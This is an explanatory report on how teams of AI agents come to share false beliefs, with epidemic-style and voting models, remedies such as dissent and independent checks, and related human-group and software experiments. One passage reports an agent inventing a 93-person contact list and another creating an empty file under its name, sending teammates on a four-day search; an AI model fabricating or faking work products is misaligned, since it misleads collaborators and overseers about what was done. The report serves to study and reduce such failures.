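# Mixed-model teams, assigned dissent and independent checks as remedies for shared false beliefs among AI agents

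## How teams of AI agents come to share a false belief

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps. It plans, uses a tool such as a web search or a code interpreter, reads the result and plans again. An agent team is several agents working on one task, linked so that one agent's output can change what another does. The links can be messages in ordinary language, structured requests between programs, or folders that several agents read and write, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government's industry department.

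Each agent works from its own context, the text available to the model at that moment, and learns about the rest of the job only from what others pass on. They often pass on a summary because the full history is too long, and summaries tend to keep conclusions but leave out the evidence for them. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares such teams to computers on a network, where one machine can keep using a value that another has already changed.

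When agents reuse each other's work, they can also spread each other's mistakes. An *error cascade* is the spread of one agent's mistake to others that reuse its output. A team is in *false consensus* when most of its agents come to rely on the same false claim and keep relying on it. Saying that an agent holds a false belief means only that its output depends on a false claim. Researchers have already used agent teams to design nanobodies, a kind of small antibody, and in work like that, later steps build on any false claim in the shared record. Reid and colleagues warn that a failure can spread through a team faster than a person can step in. An organisation that left most of its work to agents would also have fewer people in a position to notice the failure.

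Most teams use one of three layouts. In a chain, each agent hands its work to the next. In a hub layout, a coordinator assigns tasks and collects the results, and the workers do not message one another. Commercial coding tools that start several helpers in parallel use this layout. In an everyone-to-everyone layout, every agent reads every message. Ten agents need nine channels in a hub layout and 45 in an everyone-to-everyone layout.

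A team's communication layout affects which agents receive an error, and when. In a chain, the error passes from one agent to the next, and agents near the end may never see its original source. In a hub layout, a worker's mistake spreads only if the coordinator accepts it, but the coordinator's own mistake goes to every worker at once. When all agents read each other's messages, one agent can receive the same false claim from four others in a single round and can't easily tell whether they reached it independently. No layout is safe by itself. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted an error in teams on six common software frameworks, two for each layout, and it reached every agent in five of the six. Loose coordination also causes other problems. In coding teams of up to five agents, Mieczkowski and colleagues found a median of 4 failed tests when tasks were assigned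 in advance and 19 when the agents divided the work themselves, partly because they overwrote one another's files or started on a function before the code it needed existed.

### An outdated notice

The error that Xie and colleagues planted was an outdated notice that a data source had moved. In an invented case based on a similar notice, a team of agents has to find out whether floods on a certain river have become more frequent.

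1. The search agent looks for the river's gauge records and finds a notice in the project folder: the records have moved from archive A to archive B. The notice is six years old. The archive's staff later gave up the move, so archive A still receives new measurements, while archive B holds a copy that lacks the last six years. The search agent writes in the team's notes that the records are in archive B.
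2. The analysis agent reads the note, loads the file from archive B and fits a trend. The file opens normally and the statistics are correct for the data in it. Most of the big floods fall in the missing years, and the analysis agent reports that floods have not become more frequent.
3. The writing agent drafts the paper. It looks for something to support the choice of data, finds the analysis, sees that it used archive B, and writes that the analysis confirms archive B as the current source.

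The project folder now holds three documents that agree, but all three rest on one old notice. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces cascades to three habits, all of which appear in the river team. The analysis agent treated a colleague's output as a premise, the writing agent treated repetition as support, and the unverified claim remains in the folder for the next project to reuse.

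Careful work at later steps does not necessarily correct an earlier error. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) reports a case in which two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to agree on a route through a small street map. Only one could see the walls, and it listed their positions with rows and columns swapped. The other corrected some coordinates and verified the route step by step, but it never questioned the list of walls, and the agreed route was based on the wrong positions.

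Errors do not always grow as work passes from one agent to the next. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested chains of agents across ten fields of knowledge. In three-agent chains, the score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, though factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The result probably differs from the river case because the later agents could check the claims they received. Each agent had the original question and, on general knowledge, could compare another agent's claim with what it had learned in training, whereas the agents in the river case had not learned in training where their team's gauge records were.

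### The same mistake twice, or one mistake copied

The river team's error spread by copying, since only the search agent read the notice. If all three agents had instead opened the project folder, read the notice themselves, and concluded without communicating that the records were in archive B, they would have shared the error without copying it. The documents might look exactly the same in both cases.

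In *Independent Opinions*, the philosophers Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) distinguish two ways that opinions in a human group can depend on one another. People can influence each other, and a majority that blindly follows one opinion leader is no wiser than the leader. A common cause can also lead people to the same mistake without any contact between them. In their example, sunny weather puts every juror in a lenient mood, so one juror's mistaken "innocent" makes the next juror's more likely even though the two have never spoken.

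Agents can come to share a false belief for many reasons, such as running on the same underlying model, having similar training text, or reading the same misleading document. Some questions are also hard for all of them. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), a study of how well models judge their teammates, attributes most of the association between models' errors to this shared difficulty, which by itself predicts joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent. Mixing models did not remove this part of the association.

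In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a common cause and a local error separately by feeding errors to question-answering teams with six designs and three model sizes. An error in the task input that all the agents shared lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, while an error in one agent's input lowered it by roughly 2 to 4. Some of the gap arises because the shared error reached more agents. When only one agent received the error, other agents that read the task input still had the correct text, whereas the river team's analysis agent had none.

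When several agents independently make the same mistake, discussion rarely corrects it. In *Beyond Final Accuracy*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a small model answer each question alone, then let one read another's message and revise its answer. When both of these agents had started wrong, the revised answer was right in 0.3 to 2.6% of cases. Agents that reconsidered without reading a message did slightly better in nearly every comparison.

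A remedy can work on one source of shared error and miss another. If several agents read a misleading notice, it helps if one of them runs on a model that tends to check dates. But if a single agent reads the notice and passes on one line, an agent running on a different model has only that line to judge by. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace. In a team that already mixed models, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people, a Claude model created an empty file under the list's name, and four agents spent four days searching for the contents. Keeping agents apart until each has answered prevents copying, but it doesn't help when the same notice misleads them all.

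### Four remedies

Reid and colleagues list versions of all four remedies, including a devil's advocate agent and votes in which no agent sees the others' answers.

A *mixed-model team* runs its agents on models from different developers or model families, while a *same-model team* runs them all on one model. Mixing is meant to keep agents from making the same mistake. If only one agent does the search, mixing only changes which model might make a mistake there. An analysis agent on a different model might notice that the records stop six years ago, and a writing agent on a different model might notice that a study that used archive B is not evidence for archive B, but mixing models does not require either agent to check.

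An *assigned dissenter* is instructed to argue against the prevailing answer, regardless of what it would otherwise say. To dispute the search agent's note, it would have to argue that the records are somewhere else, and it might find the date of the notice while doing so. To dispute the analysis, it would quite likely attack the statistics, which are sound. It could point out the circular confirmation in the draft if it can see where the analysis got its data. But it would have objected to a correct note just as firmly, so the team can't tell from its objection alone whether a note is wrong. Many experiments place the dissenter in a *debate*, a procedure in which agents answer, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds.

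A *reviewer* is a related but separate remedy that inspects finished work for faults and can accept or reject it. A team could place one after any of the three steps. The reviewer would have the evidence to reject the search agent's note, or anything that depends on it, if it could open archive A, but not if it read only the team's own files, which all agree with one another.

In *independent re-derivation*, an agent produces a result again from the original inputs, without seeing the first result or the reasoning behind it. Its value depends heavily on which inputs count as original. An agent that starts from the file in archive B will reproduce the flat trend exactly. One that starts from the project folder will see the notice and may repeat the search agent's mistake, which would leave the team worse off, with two separate findings in favour of archive B instead of one. An agent has the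 best chance of avoiding the error if it starts from the question itself and searches for the records afresh. At the writing step, re-derivation would mean establishing which archive is current without reading the draft or the analysis.

*Grounding* requires a tool output behind a claim, such as a test run, a retrieved document or a proof check, before other agents may rely on it. The search agent passes a lax version of this rule, because the notice is a retrieved document. Requiring the agent to query both archives and report the date of the latest measurement in each stops the error at the first step. The analysis agent has a tool output, but it backs a claim about the file, not the river. The writing agent's confirmation fails under any rule that doesn't count another agent's summary as backing.

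### What studies measure

*Final accuracy* is the share of tasks on which the team's last answer is right. *Adoption* is the share of agents that take up a false claim. Xie and colleagues count an agent as an adopter if its output states the claim or its conclusion depends on it, and they exclude agents that mention the claim to reject it. This exclusion is easy to misapply. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-scored a study of travel-planning agents and found that an automated judge had penalized agents for reporting a teammate's error.

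*Harmful revision* occurs when an agent changes its answer to a wrong one under the influence of others. In the experiment by Li and colleagues on medical exam questions, agents that started with the right answer kept it 80% of the time when they saw only another agent's wrong answer, and 42% of the time when they saw that agent's full reasoning.

*Usable output* is the share of runs that deliver something complete enough to use. Without this measure, a remedy can look better than it is, since a rule that blocked every message would cut adoption of the false belief to zero. Accuracy figures also obscure this kind of failure because they count it as just another wrong answer. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, the model provider's content filter had shut down the coordinating agent, and the surrounding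 software then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

Final accuracy can hide a cascade because corrections and new errors cancel out. On the medical questions, compared with revising alone, reading a colleague's full reasoning turned 86 wrong answers into right ones and 75 right ones into wrong ones, a net gain of 11 in 720 revisions. On school mathematics problems, Li and colleagues estimated that accuracy differed by at most 0.11 points between ways of revising. Yet the share of right answers that agents kept after reading a message from a colleague who was wrong ranged from 47% to 74%. Every agent got most of the same problems right anyway, so changes on the rest had little effect on overall accuracy.

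A team can also reach the right answer while holding a false belief. If floods on the river had not become more frequent, the team's answer would have been correct even though it used the wrong archive. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports at least one error in 91.2% of 500 debates that ended correctly. The failed debates differed in that their errors persisted. A wrong framing of the problem lasted through 60% of them, compared with 8% of the successful ones. Errors of agreement became more common in the second round, when agents first saw one another's answers.

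It is hard to tell from a wrong answer where the error began. Wang and colleagues used a Claude model as annotator to trace 95 failed runs of six agent systems back to the earliest fault in each. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

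## What mathematical models say about agreement, dissent and checking

The simplest team to analyse has agents that answer without communicating and a program that counts their votes. No agent can copy another's mistake, so the errors they share come from common causes or from chance, and the mathematics of voting shows how much damage a common cause can do. Two newer models add communication. One describes how a false claim passes from agent to agent, and the other describes when a team that starts out wrong can recover through discussion. All of these models simplify heavily, and they are most useful for showing which quantity a remedy has to change.

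### Questions that defeat every model

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic argument for majority voting in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, his theorem concerns a choice between two answers and assumes that voters are competent (each is right more often than not) and independent (one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely). Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty.

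Suppose three models each get 20% of questions wrong, and their errors are independent. All three are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of questions. Exactly two are wrong on 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 9.6%. A majority is therefore wrong on 10.4%, about half the error rate of one model.

Now suppose that all three models get the same 10% of questions wrong, and that their errors on the rest are independent. Each model is still wrong on 20% of questions overall, so it must get one in nine of the others wrong (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2). All three fail together on 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³, or about 10.1% of questions, and the majority is wrong on 13.1%. Testing the models one at a time would not distinguish the two cases, even though joint failure is more than twelve times as common in the second.

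The gap widens as more models vote:

| Models voting | Majority wrong if errors are independent | Majority wrong if 10% of questions defeat every model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% |

If all the models fail together on 10% of questions, adding voters can't bring the majority's error rate below 10%. A mixed-model team therefore helps mainly by reducing these shared failures. If mixing models cut them from 10% to 5% of questions without changing each model's accuracy, the majority of nine models would be wrong on 5.7% of questions instead of 10.1%.

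The idea that some inputs are hard for everyone is much older than language models. Engineers who needed very reliable software, for flight control for example, considered having several teams write the same program separately and letting a majority vote decide each output. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum, gave every possible input a difficulty, meaning the share of programmers whose program would fail on it. If an input has difficulty θ, two programs picked at random both fail on it with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives

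chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

If two programs failed independently, the chance of both failing on a random input would be the square of the average failure probability. The actual chance is higher by the variance in that probability across inputs, so programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard. They can fail together even when their programmers make different mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee compare the effect of varying difficulty to tossing two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If both coins are tossed under the same condition, and each condition is equally likely, either coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

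How much this matters depends on how difficulty varies. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on that, so they tried hypothetical distributions. In one, the average program failed on one input in 5,000, and at most a tenth of the programs failed on any one input. A vote among five programs would have brought the failure rate below one in a billion if errors had been independent, but with the varying difficulty it took seventeen programs.

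In some of Eckhardt and Lee's invented cases, adding programs to a vote raised the failure rate. On an input that 60% of programmers get wrong, a single program fails 60% of the time, a vote among three fails 65% of the time and a vote among five 68%, because voting favours whatever most voters produce. In another case, the failure rate was lowest with seven programs and rose slightly as more were added. Eckhardt and Lee thought that inputs that most programmers get wrong were perhaps very unlikely. Such inputs are easier to imagine for language models, since a popular misconception in the training text could mislead most of them. Adding voters would then make the wrong answer more likely to win.

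### A limit that pairwise correlation can't reveal

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help*, uses the all-wrong rate *w*, the share of questions on which every model in a pool is wrong. Any method that outputs one of the models' answers must also be wrong on those questions, so its accuracy can't exceed 1 − *w*. This limit applies to votes, routers (which pick one model for each question) and cascades (which ask a cheap model first and pass doubtful questions to a stronger one). In the example with common failures, *w* is 10.1%, so the limit is 89.9%, and the vote among three models reaches 86.9%.

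A low *w* means only that at least one model is usually right. The team still has to find out which one, so a low *w* doesn't guarantee that combining models will work well. The limit doesn't apply to a procedure that can produce an answer none of the models gave, such as having an agent derive the result again with a better tool. A debate can also do this in principle, though Li and colleagues found that two agents who had both started wrong rarely ended up right.

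Developers who want to know whether mixing models will help usually look at pairwise error correlation, which measures how far two models tend to fail on the same questions, beyond what their accuracy implies. Chen proves that this number can't determine *w*. The proof compares two pools of three models. In both pools each model is wrong on half of the questions, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter, which is what independence would give, so every pairwise correlation is zero. The pools can be written out for four equally common types of question:

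| Type of question | Models wrong in pool A | Models wrong in pool B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | only 1 |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | only 2 |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | only 3 |

In every case, at least one model in pool A is right, so *w* is zero. In pool B, *w* is a quarter. No statistic about single models or pairs of models distinguishes the two pools.

The same table shows that *w* alone doesn't predict how well a vote will do. If each question has two possible answers, the majority in pool A is wrong on three of the four types of question, even though the limit there is 100%. In pool B the limit is 75%, and the majority reaches it. A router that picked the right model for each question would therefore do better than a majority vote in pool A, but not in pool B.

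Chen doesn't present the mathematics as new, and Eckhardt and Lee had already doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how programs fail together. Chen adds that estimates based on pairs get worse as the pool grows. A Gaussian copula, a standard statistical model, predicts that *w* falls towards zero as models join when it is fitted to the pairwise correlation. But if every model gets the same 10% of questions wrong, the true *w* levels off at 10%. The practical remedy is to give every model the same graded questions and count how often all of them fail. Chen found that 67 models all failed about 5% of the time on one set of mathematics problems.

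### Spread from agent to agent

When agents read one another's work, one agent's mistake can spread to others even if they have no common cause of error. Xie and colleagues model this spread much as epidemiologists model an infection. Each agent has a chance *s* of relying on the false claim in a given round, and two rates determine how that chance changes. The transmission rate *b* is the chance that an agent adopts the claim from one neighbour in a round. The recovery rate δ is the chance that an agent drops it.

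1. An agent that relies on the claim still does so in the next round with probability 1 − δ.
2. An agent that doesn't rely on it gets one chance of adopting it from each agent whose output it reads. It escapes only if all of these attempts fail.

For an agent that reads neighbours with chances *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, this gives

new *s* = (1 − δ) × *s* + (1 − *s*) × [1 − (1 − *b* × *s*₁) × (1 − *b* × *s*₂) × …]

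Xie and colleagues estimated *b* at 0.37 for five agents who all read one another. At that rate, an agent adopts the claim 37% of the time after reading one colleague who relies on it, 60% after reading two, and 84% after reading four. The rule counts four repetitions as four separate attempts to persuade, even if all four trace back to one source. The river team's writing agent behaved in much the same way.

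While few agents rely on the claim, the rule becomes much simpler. The factor 1 − *s* is close to 1, and the bracket is close to *b* × (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + …). If all five agents have the same small chance *s*, each reads four others, so the new chance is about (1 − δ + 4*b*) × *s*. It grows if 4*b* is larger than δ. For other layouts, a number λ takes the place of the 4, and the condition for early growth is

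*b* × λ > δ

The spectral radius of the communication graph, λ, is the factor by which the number of message paths grows per round in the long run. If a coordinator messages four workers and each replies, the number of paths quadruples every two rounds, so λ is 2.

For the five fully connected agents, *b* × λ is 0.37 × 4 = 1.48. The recovery rate is a probability and can't exceed 1, so no recovery rate is high enough to prevent early growth. Even if every agent dropped the claim after one round, it would have passed it to about one and a half others by then. Stopping early growth therefore requires less transmission. *b* would have to be below 0.25 if agents always dropped the claim after a round, below 0.125 if they dropped it half the time, and below about 0.006 at the recovery rate of 0.025 that Xie and colleagues estimated for this team.

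The recovery rate still affects how many agents end up relying on the claim. If one runs the rule forward with *b* = 0.37, the share relying on it settles at about 97% when the recovery rate is 0.025, 54% when it is 0.5 and 23% when it is 1. Correcting agents after they have adopted the claim reduces how many rely on it, but the claim keeps circulating.

The remedies act on different parts of this rule. Grounding lowers *b* by holding back unsupported claims. Xie and colleagues built a layer that screened claims before other agents saw them, and it lowered the estimated *b* from 0.26 to 0.05 in one framework. A reviewer also lowers *b* if it inspects work before release, but once other agents have read the work, it can only raise δ. Independent re-derivation removes channels altogether, since an agent that hasn't seen a result can't pick up an error from it.

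Mixing models would lower *b* for some agents but perhaps not for others. Suppose one of the five agents runs on a model that never accepts the claim, but the agent doesn't share its doubts. The other four still read one another, so λ among them is 3 and *b* × λ is 1.11, which is still too high for any recovery rate to prevent growth. One such agent therefore doesn't protect the rest. With two, *b* × λ drops to 0.74.

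The estimate of 0.37 measures repetition more than belief. To get a clean signal, Xie and colleagues planted a random codeword, which is neither true nor false, and counted an agent as infected when the codeword appeared in its output. They also fitted the rule to logs of planted malicious claims and got rates of 0.36 and 0.27 for two frameworks in which all agents read one another. Either rate would still put *b* × λ above 1 in a team of five. The rule applies equally to true and false claims, so anything that lowers *b* for every message also slows corrections and useful findings.

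The growth condition fails on a one-way chain. If each of five agents reads only the one before it, no message returns to an earlier agent, so every path ends within four steps and λ is 0. Since *b* × 0 can never exceed δ, the condition predicts no early growth. Yet when Xie and colleagues tested such a chain, 92% of the agents ended up with the codeword, and the best-fitting rates were *b* = 0.92 and δ = 0.005.

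This is because λ describes growth over many rounds in a team whose messages travel in loops. A chain has no loops, and an error needs only four steps to reach everyone, so its spread depends on the chance that it survives each handover. At 0.92 per handover, the codeword reaches the fifth agent on the first pass with probability 0.92⁴, or 72%, and later rounds give it further chances. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) uses the same multiplication for useful findings that agents summarise and pass up a tree. A team in which a coordinator instructs four workers and receives no replies also has a λ of 0, though the coordinator's mistake can reach all four in one round.

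Xie and colleagues describe the condition as a heuristic, not a guarantee. It makes sense for teams that discuss, but it shouldn't reassure anyone who runs a pipeline. For pipelines like the river team, the multiplication suggests checking early as a rule of thumb, because a check at the first handover protects every later agent and one at the last handover protects only the final agent.

### When agents keep dissent to themselves

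In the epidemic model, an agent that knows better has no effect on its colleagues. *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models teams in which such an agent can speak up or stay quiet. Each agent privately holds one of two answers, only one of which is right, and makes a public statement that may differ from its private answer.

1. The agent sees the statements of at least three others and notes which answer most of them gave.
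2. If the majority agrees with its private answer, it states that answer.
3. If the majority disagrees, the agent goes along with it in public with probability *c*, the withholding rate. An agent that does so also takes over the majority answer in private with probability *a*.
4. An agent that states its own answer may reconsider it. The chance is ρ times the share of visible statements that disagree with it. An agent that reconsiders ends up with the right answer with probability *r*.

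The hardest situation is a very large team in which almost every agent is wrong. Suppose 100 agents in such a team are right, with ρ = 1, *r* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.5. If the withholding rate is 0.3, 30 of the 100 go along with the majority, and half of those adopt the wrong answer, a loss of 15. The other 70 speak up. They see only disagreement, so all of them reconsider, and 20% end up wrong, a loss of 14. But their 70 statements also prompt about 70 wrong agents to reconsider, and 80% of those end up right, a gain of 56. The number of agents that are right therefore rises from 100 to 127.

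With a withholding rate of 0.7, the same calculation gives losses of 35 and 6 and a gain of only 24. The 100 shrink to 83, and in later rounds the right answer dies out. (The wrong agents actually respond to a statement one round later. This delay changes the speed of growth but not whether there is any.)

In symbols, the right minority loses a share *c* × *a* through silence and (1 − *c*) × ρ × (1 − *r*) through reconsidering, and it gains (1 − *c*) × ρ × *r*. Mansuri and colleagues combine the two effects of speaking up into a net correction rate, γ = ρ × (2*r* − 1). The minority grows if (1 − *c*) × γ is larger than *c* × *a*, which means that *c* must be below

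*c*\* = γ / (γ + *a*)

With the values above, γ is 0.6 and *c*\* is 0.6 / 1.1, or about 0.55. If agents never came to believe the answers they stated out of conformity, *a* would be 0 and *c*\* would be 1. Polite silence would then slow the recovery but not prevent it, as long as some agents still spoke up.

The threshold depends heavily on *r*. If *r* is 0.5, an agent that reconsiders is as likely to end up wrong as right. Speaking up then gains as many right agents as it loses, so γ is 0 and no amount of openness helps. Below 0.5, open dissent does harm. With *r* = 0.4 and every agent dissenting openly, a group of 100 right agents loses 60 and gains 40, which leaves 80. Dissent helps only if agents who reconsider tend towards the truth, which they don't always do. On one benchmark of multi-step questions, Mansuri and colleagues estimated a negative γ for every team they tested.

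Instructing an agent to disagree can make dissent visible, but it does not improve *r*. The model has no assigned dissenter, but it is easy to add one to a team of five that otherwise agrees. Each of the other four sees one objection among four statements, so with ρ = 1 each reconsiders with probability 0.25. With *r* = 0.8, each has a 20% chance of moving to the right answer if the four are wrong (0.25 × 0.8), and a 5% chance of moving to the wrong answer if they are right (0.25 × 0.2). In the first round, the dissenter therefore does more good than harm only if the team would otherwise be wrong more than 20% of the time. For other values of *r*, the break-even point is 1 − *r*. On these assumptions, a team that is right 90% of the time would do better without a dissenter, unless it could use one only when its answer looked doubtful.

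Collecting every agent's answer before any discussion reveals early disagreement, because no agent has yet seen a majority to go along with. Grounding should raise *r*, because an agent that reconsiders with a test result has better evidence than a count of opinions. The model is less informative about mixed-model teams because it gives every agent the same rates.

The threshold also describes an extreme case, a very large team in which only a tiny minority is right. In a team of five, a single right agent is already a fifth of the team. Above *c*\*, a team can still end up right if enough of its agents start out right. An exchange between two agents has no threshold, because the one visible statement is always the majority. According to Mansuri and colleagues, two possible answers are the worst case, because all the wrong agents give the same answer. With more possible answers, wrong agents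 also disagree with one another, which gives them reasons to reconsider.

Perhaps the model's most important omission is evidence. Its agents react only to how many others disagree with them, not to facts that others bring up. When Mansuri and colleagues compared the model with real teams, it underestimated how often teams recovered from a wrong initial majority. The recoveries it missed happened when agents shared clues that the others had not seen.

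## Experiments with people: devil's advocates and separately written programs

Two of the four remedies are older than language models. Researchers have tested devil's advocates in human groups since the 1970s, and in the 1980s software engineers tested a form of independent re-derivation by having many people write the same program separately. The research on groups also covers facts that only some members know, which the model of withheld dissent leaves out.

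### Clues that only one member holds

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, ran a mock political caucus in which group members read about the candidates alone and then chose one together. They divided up the facts so that the best candidate looked worse to every member. A textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives a simplified version with three members and two candidates, A and B. All three members share three facts in favour of B and one in favour of A, and each also knows one fact in favour of A that the others don't. Each member therefore knows three facts for B and two for A, but together they know four for A. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*, because the right answer appears only when members pool the facts they hold separately.

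*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) reports that 83% of groups chose the best candidate when every member had all the facts, but only 18% did with a hidden profile, where each member had only some of them. It gives two reasons for the difference. Groups tend to bargain over members' initial preferences instead of going through the facts. The facts they do discuss are mostly ones that everybody knows, since more people can mention them, or ones that support the speaker's own preference.

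The river team also had a small hidden profile. Together, the date of the notice and the gap in the file suggest that nobody had updated archive B since the move. But each fact was available to a different agent, and each agent passed on only its conclusion.

Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help. In some groups of four, they gave two members facts that favoured option B and the other two members facts that favoured option C, although option A was the best. Of these groups, 12% chose A, compared with 24% of groups in which all the members' facts favoured B.

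Schulz-Hardt and colleagues ran a better controlled test, in which groups of three students chose a pilot for an airline. Candidate C had seven good points and three bad ones, and the other three candidates each had four good and six bad. Each student saw only six of the ten points about each candidate, selected so that C looked worst. The students wrote down whom they preferred, and the researchers used these choices to form the groups.

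| Members before the discussion | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Disagreed, and nobody preferred C | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Disagreed, and one member preferred C | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement seems to have helped even when nobody was right at the start. The evidence is thin, because one more success among the 28 groups that agreed would have made the difference statistically insignificant. A plausible explanation is that groups with dissent had more thorough discussions. They talked for 26 minutes on average instead of 15, and mentioned 71% of the available facts instead of 54%. In one group that agreed, the members only compared preferences and mentioned no facts.

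The larger gain came from having a member who already preferred C. An instruction to disagree can't supply that. (The researchers couldn't assign this preference at random either, so some of the gain may be due to the kind of student who spotted C.)

### Assigned and sincere dissent

The dissent in those groups was *sincere*, meaning that members argued for candidates they really preferred. A devil's advocate's dissent is *assigned*.

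In management research, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared devil's advocacy with ordinary consensus-seeking and with *dialectical inquiry*, in which a group debates two plans that rest on opposite assumptions. Schweiger and Sandberg's 1989 follow-up, *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, used new data and found that groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry made significantly better recommendations than their average member did alone, while consensus groups did not. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk (1995) found that groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose a better one than groups that used dialectical inquiry or an expert-based approach. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite a 1990 review by Schwenk as finding that such techniques generally improve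 decisions.

Devil's advocacy also has drawbacks. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, reports an experiment with 25 groups in which devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry but took longer. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that devil's advocacy improved the decisions of hidden-profile teams but also caused more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. Similar experiments suggest that the benefit shrinks when the profile is harder to uncover.

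It isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from the objections themselves. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that techniques like devil's advocacy also structure the discussion, which may help by itself. The results of *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* fit this suspicion. Han and Martelaro (2026) divided 45 design students into three groups. They asked one group only to reflect on their proposals, gave another written steps for thinking through conflicts between the people affected, and had an AI agent raise objections with the third. Both the written steps and the agent led to more reconsideration and more improvements than reflection alone, though students who faced the agent generated and discarded more ideas than those with the written steps.

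Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that kept a dissenter's arguments the same in order to separate the effect of sincerity from the effect of content. Each participant considered a compensation case and read arguments that seemed to come from other people, though the researchers had written them in advance. Two of these people agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low. In the conditions with dissent, a third argued for a high sum, using identical arguments whether they were presented as a sincere opinion or as a response to the experimenter's supposed request for a devil's advocate.

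*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that in an earlier comparison of this kind, the devil's advocate mainly led people to strengthen their original view. The paper's own experiment varied what people knew about the advocate's real opinion and measured the quantity and quality of the solutions they came up with. The advocate agreed with the assigned position, disagreed with it, or didn't reveal an opinion. A sincere minority who took up the position unprompted was more effective than all three, even the advocate who believed the assigned position.

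Nemeth's explanation is that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending (interview in Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*). Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey compared genuine and contrived dissent in a 2002 study of how groups search for information. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite that study as evidence that exposure to a dissenting minority makes people more receptive to facts that contradict their preference.

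In these experiments, assigned dissent worked better than unstructured agreement but worse than dissent from a member who really disagreed. However, a group that agrees on a false claim may have no sincere dissenter.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Eckhardt and Lee analysed *N-version programming*, which takes a vote among separately written versions of one program. The Airbus A310 had a simpler arrangement for its slats and flaps, with two programs that disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. The expected gain in reliability depended on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

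Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a carefully tested reference program. They counted a program as failing on an input if any of its 241 outputs was wrong.

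The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. To find out how often they should fail together by chance, Knight and Leveson proceeded as follows:

1. From each program's own failure rate, they calculated the chance that no program fails on a random input, assuming independence.
2. They calculated the chance that exactly one fails.
3. They subtracted both from 1, which leaves the chance that two or more fail.

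If the programs failed independently, a million inputs would produce about 127 joint failures, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, which is about 100 standard deviations above the expected number. A difference of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. At least three programs failed on 704 of those 1,255 inputs, and eight programs failed on two of them.

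Contact between the students can't easily explain this, since the shared faults all involved programs from both universities. Some students made the same mistake. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson report in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that other joint failures came from seemingly unrelated mistakes in different parts of the programs. Some inputs were hard to handle correctly, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

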